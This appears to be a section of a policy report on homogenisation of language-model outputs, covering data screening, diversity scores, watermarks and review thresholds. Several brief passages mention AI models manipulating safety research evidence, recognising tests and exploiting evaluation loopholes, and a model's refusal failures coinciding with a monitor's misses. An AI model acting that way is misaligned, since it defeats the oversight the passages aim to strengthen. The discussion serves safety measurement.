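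Regulators also have limited capacity. The experts who drafted the EU chapter assumed it would apply to only five to 15 companies, and they recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Staff who assess creative writing would have less time to assess cyberattack risks. A rule limited to the largest developers would also miss many of the smaller models that contribute to homogenisation.

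More variety can make a model less safe. If a model refuses a request for help with a weapon 99% of the time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Refusals of such requests should be as uniform as possible, both within a model and across companies. A general diversity target could conflict with this, so any target would need to exclude requests where uniform responses are the aim.

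A mandatory score could also encourage bad fixes, because a developer could raise many of the existing scores by making answers longer or less coherent. This is a good reason to delay a binding threshold, but not to avoid measuring the problem.

### The case for giving slow harms an owner

Critics of narrow frameworks argue that the categories in them determine which risks get attention. *EU AI Act*, a commentary on the first draft of the EU code, warned that companies would spend so much effort on its chosen categories that they would neglect systemic risks with better evidence behind them. Although the commentary concerns an early draft and risks in general, its argument fits homogenisation, for which researchers have far more direct evidence than for some of the catastrophes in the frameworks.

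The counterargument is that the amount of evidence should not determine priorities, because a small chance of millions of deaths can deserve more attention than a well-documented decline in the variety of short stories. This is a reason not to let homogenisation displace the catastrophic risks, but it does not explain why no other document makes anyone responsible for measuring homogenisation, setting a limit on it or reporting the results. NIST's guide comes closest, but it is voluntary.

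A framework could include homogenisation without treating it as a catastrophe. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, in addition to the documents it releases with new models. Regular reports suit a slow trend like homogenisation better than a test before each release. One of Anthropic's thresholds also depends partly on how much people rely on an AI system, so its policy already covers use as well as ability.

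Safety frameworks have more reason to cover shared errors, because developers use AI to supervise AI. OpenAI's possible safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and using automated monitors to catch what gets through. Suppose the model fails to refuse 1% of dangerous requests and the monitor misses 5% of them. If the failures are independent, 0.05% get past both. If the monitor misses every request that the model fails to refuse, 1% get past both, which is 20 times as many. Testing each safeguard separately would give the same results in both cases.

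OpenAI already requires a report on how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, so it could test for this overlap without creating a new risk category. Anthropic expects that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and it warns that they could manipulate the evidence. A blind spot shared by these systems could also distort the evidence, and a search for deception might miss it because every system could be reporting its findings as accurately as it could.

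Responsibility for convergence between different companies' assistants is harder to assign. Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because one developer cannot control the total risk from AI. Similarly, a company can make its own assistant more varied, but it cannot stop its rivals from training their models on the same web pages or synthetic data. It also cannot see its rivals' conversations with users, so it cannot tell how often people who switch assistants get the same answer.

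## How a framework could monitor diversity and set thresholds

No single company can observe every kind of narrowing, so a monitoring scheme needs several levels. The illustrative scheme below uses measures from published research, but its schedule and most of its actions are invented.

| Level | What to measure | Baseline | Who measures it, and when | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Share of synthetic text, which models wrote it, and how much rare content survives | Text from before ChatGPT | The developer, before each training run | Add human text, use more source models, or give synthetic text less weight |
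| One model's outputs | Effective number of ideas, share of the top idea, and quality | The previous model, a fixed older model, and people | The developer, at each release, with outside checks | Find the training stage responsible, or change the product's built-in prompt |
| Different models | Similarity of answers, and how often models make the same mistake | Independent models of equal accuracy, and people | An independent body, twice a year | Warn users, or replace checkers that share the errors of the models they check |
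| Text in the world | Variety of style and ideas in new text, and the share AI wrote | The trend before ChatGPT | Researchers and public archives, once a year | Preserve human text, and investigate the cause of any fall |

Some of this follows existing proposals. NIST suggests that developers assess the share of synthetic data, Gu and colleagues propose tracking the outputs of successive models, and Hodel and West suggest measuring how much deployed models disagree.

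At the third level, exam questions are a weak test if models saw them in training. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looks for shared errors on Metaculus, a site where people forecast whether an event will happen by a given date. Anyone can check the answer once the date passes, and models cannot answer new questions from memory.

For choices with no correct answer, *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) provides a human baseline from coordination games. When players had no incentive to match, models' choices were much more alike than people's. Models also beat people at deliberately choosing the same option, but did much worse when the aim was to choose different ones. A framework could therefore also test whether models can vary their choices when a user asks them to.

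Testing models with one-off questions may understate the danger when models react to one another. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies AI agents in a financial market, where each agent's actions change the conditions the others face, so shared errors can build up over time. Testing for this build-up requires a simulation with many agents.

The third and fourth levels also need data from many organisations. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes a "monitoring commons" for healthcare, in which institutions log their use of language models under a shared protocol and report problems to a national database. A similar arrangement could collect competing assistants' answers to the same prompts.

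### Screening the training data

The *SynthSentry* tool estimates how far a collection of unlabelled text differs from text written before AI writing was common. It measures the variety of each document's vocabulary, how quickly its rare word sequences thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable it is. AI text tends to have less of all three: variety, rare sequences and disagreement. The tool averages the measurements over the collection and combines them into one distance:

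score = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f holds the three measurements, μ holds their averages in clean text, and Σ describes how they vary together in clean text. If the measurements varied independently, deviations of 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations would give a score of √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The developer then scores many samples of clean text and picks a cut-off that only, say, 5% of them exceed.

In the main test, the score's ranking of 36 small collections had a correlation of 0.93 with their share of artificial text. Vocabulary alone did better, at 0.97, but the artificial text was easy to spot because it came from six repetitive templates. In a harder test with documents from four small language models, the tool rated a random AI document as more suspicious than a random clean one 81% to 97% of the time. That test had only 12 documents of each kind per model.

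The method of choosing the cut-off strongly affects the false-alarm rate. With a target of 5% false alarms, a simple method wrongly flagged 21% of encyclopedic, legal and clinical samples. Using a separate set of clean documents to choose the cut-off gave a rate between 4% and 7% for all six kinds of text. Most of those samples came from templates, so real legal or clinical writing could give different results.

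Using the tool to remove suspicious text has not yet been shown to improve a model. In one experiment, the researchers mixed eight invented facts into a collection that was 70% artificial, and a small model still learned at least seven of them. Removing the most suspicious 60% of the collection made no difference. Removing 75% deleted some of the facts, and the model learned fewer.

Such a filter could even reduce diversity. Non-native speakers and writers of plain-language guides may use a narrower vocabulary, so the tool could flag their writing, which is already scarce in training data. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch what the filter removes. Processing time is another obstacle, since screening a billion tokens on one processor core would take roughly five to ten months. Running the slowest step only on borderline text cuts that time by 62%, but the researchers have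 not measured how long screening takes on faster hardware.

### Tracking and forecasting losses

Developers can also look for the effects of synthetic data in what successive models write. The SIGMA score from Gu and colleagues uses a matrix G, built from the embeddings of n answers:

score = log det(G + δI) − m log n

where m is the number of dimensions in the embeddings, I is the identity matrix and δ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The first term adds up the logarithms of the eigenvalues, each increased by δ, so a single eigenvalue close to zero pulls the whole score down. The second term removes the growth that comes from collecting more answers. Halving the error takes four times as many answers, however many the model has written in total.

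The team tested the score by retraining OPT-125M for 50 generations, each time only on text from the previous generation. When every generation started from a fresh copy of the original model, the score fell by about 150 within eight generations and then stayed near that level. Spread over the 384 dimensions, this means the eigenvalues shrank by a geometric average of about a third. When each generation started from the previous model instead, the score had fallen by 1,537 at the end, which means the eigenvalues shrank by an average of about 98%.

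The score was erratic in the second run. At generation 35 it was down by only 305, compared with about 1,300 in the generations before and after, so a single reading could have given false reassurance. The narrowing also showed up in a simpler measure, the share of distinct two-word sequences, which fell from 0.73 to 0.33 in the milder run and from 0.72 to 0.25 in the severe one. Gu and colleagues tested one small model on one subject and did not propose a score at which developers should act.

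Both tools detect narrowing that has already reached the data or the outputs, while *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* tries to forecast it. The paper distinguishes a rare category from its core, the most typical examples in that category. It counts a failure if, after six generations, the core's share of the output is less than half its original share, and it sets the acceptable risk of failure at 20%.

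The forecast combines two calculations. The first uses probability theory to find the chance that the next training set will contain a given number of rare examples, when fixed amounts come from fresh data and from the current model. The second uses single training runs to find how a new model's output depends on that number. Chaining the two calculations six times gives the risk after six generations, without training the whole sequence of models for every possible mix of data.

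On simple two-dimensional data, the forecasts were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten kinds of generator. For the tenth, the average error was 16.4 points, because the generator's errors built up over generations in a way that wasn't visible in single training runs.

Another test used images of clothing, with T-shirts as the common category and bags as the rare one. When 8 of the 128 training images in each generation were fresh and real, the forecast risk was 35% and the observed risk was 42%. With 72 real images, the figures were 11% and 9%. A 20% limit would have correctly rejected the first mix and accepted the second.

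The image experiment also shows how a coarse measure can miss a loss. When the researchers added random noise to the synthetic images, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags after six generations, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Similarly, a developer who counts only the number of texts in a dialect could miss the loss of the dialect's most distinctive features.

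Nobody has tried this method on language models. One version needed 5,694 training runs, which is feasible for tiny image generators but not for a large assistant. Even accurate forecasts can leave the safe share of real data uncertain. If the risk changes slowly as the share of real data rises, a small forecast error causes a large error in the estimated share at which the risk is 20%.

### What watermarks and provenance labels add

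*SynthSentry* estimates where text came from, while a watermark deliberately marks its origin. As the model picks each token, the software slightly favours tokens selected by a secret key, and a detector with the same key counts how often they appear. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that EU rules have required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and Anthropic does so for every Claude model released after the rules took effect.

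Developers could use watermarks to filter AI text out of their training data, as *BitMark* (2025) proposes for images, but the filter would miss a lot of it. Watermarks are hard to detect in code and short factual answers because the model has few choices of token. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues on two open-weight models, detection on code was close to chance. Paraphrasing and translation also weaken the watermark. A person's own writing can carry the watermark too, if a watermarked model has edited it.

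*Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2026) shows how much such errors affect estimates of how common different items are. If a share r of n samples is real, the batch is as useful as about n × r² real samples when the real ones can't be identified, and n × r when they can. The table applies the paper's formulas to 100,000 texts and a hypothetical detector that misclassifies 10% of human texts and 10% of AI texts.

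| Real share of the batch | Value without labels | Value with the detector | Value with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 4,500 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 75 | 1,000 |

The detector recovers almost half of the possible value when 10% of the texts are real, but less than a tenth when 1% are. Kanabar and Gastpar prove that as the share of real texts approaches zero, a watermark helps substantially only if the rate of missed AI texts also approaches zero.

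Watermarking can itself make a model's outputs less varied, because a single fixed key makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike. Developers can reduce this effect by varying the seed. Researchers disagree about watermarking's other effects. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) reports harm to truthfulness, safety and helpfulness in seven models, while Nemecek and colleagues found that watermarking affected prose no more than changing the seed did. Neither result establishes how watermarking affects commercial assistants, because no company has released matching outputs with and without the watermark.

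Provenance labels record a text's source in data stored alongside it. They don't depend on detecting patterns in the text, but people can remove them or never add them. They are most reliable inside a company, where a developer can log which model wrote each post-training example. The developer could also use this log to count how many models the examples came from.

### A worked threshold

Suppose a developer gives the same 100 open-ended prompts to its current model and to its successor, collects 50 answers to each, and groups the answers by idea. The (geometric) average of the effective number of ideas is 6.0 for the current model and 4.8 for the new one, so

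ratio = 4.8 / 6.0 = 0.80

If the developer's framework requires a review whenever the ratio is below 0.85, the new model appears to need one. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The ratio varies from prompt to prompt, so a different 100 prompts would give a different average. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. Its standard error is then 0.5/√100, or 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is

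exp(ln 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.05) = 0.73 to 0.88

The whole interval is below 1, so the new model's answers have almost certainly narrowed. But the interval includes 0.85, so the developer cannot be confident that the ratio is below the trigger. With 400 prompts and the same average, the interval would be 0.76 to 0.84, which is entirely below the trigger.

If the framework required a review only when the whole interval was below 0.85, the developer could avoid a review by using fewer prompts, which widens the interval. With 25 prompts, the interval would run from 0.66 to 0.97. A framework can prevent this by fixing the number of prompts in advance, or by requiring a larger test whenever the average is below 0.85. The prompts also need to cover many topics, because a hundred prompts about the same few topics provide much less information than a hundred unrelated ones. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate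 their intervals over topics.

Small samples also bias the effective number downward, because they often miss rare ideas. A model with six equally common ideas scores about 5.7 on average with 50 answers per prompt, but only about 4.5 with 10. If the developer compared 50 saved answers from the old model with 10 from the new one, the ratio would be 0.78 and trigger a review even if the models were identical.

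Using equally small samples creates the opposite problem. If each model gives 10 answers, a model with ten equally common ideas scores about 5.9 and a model with six scores about 4.5, so the measured ratio is 0.76 when the true ratio is 0.60. The developer can reduce both errors by collecting more answers.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the statistics. Suppose the first release has 6.0 effective ideas and each new release has 10% fewer than the one before.

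| Release | Effective number | Ratio to the previous release | Ratio to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.4 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Second | 4.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Third | 4.4 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Fourth | 3.9 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

A trigger of 0.85 relative to the previous release would never require a review, however long the decline lasted. If the same trigger were relative to the original model, it would require a review at the second release. An absolute minimum of 4.0 ideas would not require one until the fourth release, and it would allow the drop from 6.0 to 4.8 in the first example.

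An absolute minimum can reflect what people need, but someone has to justify the number, and it would also miss a sudden fall from 20 ideas to 10. If a group of people gave an effective 12 ideas on the same prompts, even the original model was narrow, but if they gave four, the new model is still more varied than they are. Until such human data exists, comparing each release with both its predecessor and a fixed older model would catch sudden and gradual declines.

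### Whether developers could game the score

A score that can delay a release gives developers a reason to look for easy ways to raise it. They could train on the test prompts, or reword the built-in prompt, which can raise embedding scores without clearly adding ideas. Models might also behave differently during tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

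An independent tester could make gaming harder by keeping the prompts secret and replacing them regularly, but this would not help if the score measured the wrong thing. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that no measure of similarity in meaning has been validated at the scale of current claims about homogenisation. They propose collecting human judgements on matched sets of answers, then checking which measures match those judgements. Language models can't easily replace the human judges, because they tend to rate text more highly when it resembles their own.

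Greater diversity can also reduce accuracy, since wrong or incoherent answers can raise a diversity score. A framework can limit this by testing models only on open-ended prompts and counting only ideas that meet a minimum quality standard. For shared errors, the better measure is the number of mistakes that every checker misses.

### Who would be responsible

No single company can prevent convergence between assistants, but each makes choices that affect it, such as which models write its synthetic data and which ones check its outputs. A framework could hold each company responsible for those choices and have an independent body measure convergence across the market.

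Someone must also decide which differences count. A model that offers six metaphors for time, all from English poetry, could score higher than one that offers four from four different literary traditions. More variety is not always better for the people affected. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* finds that concern for people's agency favours using different decision algorithms in some respects and a single shared one in others.

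A framework can't reduce these choices to a formula, but it can require the developer to publish them and to report results separately for different languages and topics. The *SynthSentry* tool does something similar on a small scale. For every collection it screens, it records the cut-off, the reference text and the role of the person who approved the decision.

### Reporting without a threshold

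The invented trigger of 0.85 has no scientific basis, because no study has connected a level of narrowing to a level of harm. A fall to 0.80 might do no damage in advice about gifts but a lot in answers about politics. Bengio and colleagues call the general form of this problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

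Developers could begin by publishing the scores with no automatic consequences. This would give them less reason to game the results, and give researchers the data to test whether people who use a narrower model produce more similar work. But a company could publish worse scores every year and do nothing. A trigger that required a public explanation, but did not block the release, would put some pressure on the company without treating an arbitrary number as a safety limit.

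For shared errors between safeguards, a developer can derive the threshold from the harm it wants to prevent. Suppose it decides that no more than 0.1% of dangerous requests may get past both the model and a monitor. If the model fails to refuse 1% of dangerous requests, the monitor must catch at least 90% of that 1%, however well it does on the rest.
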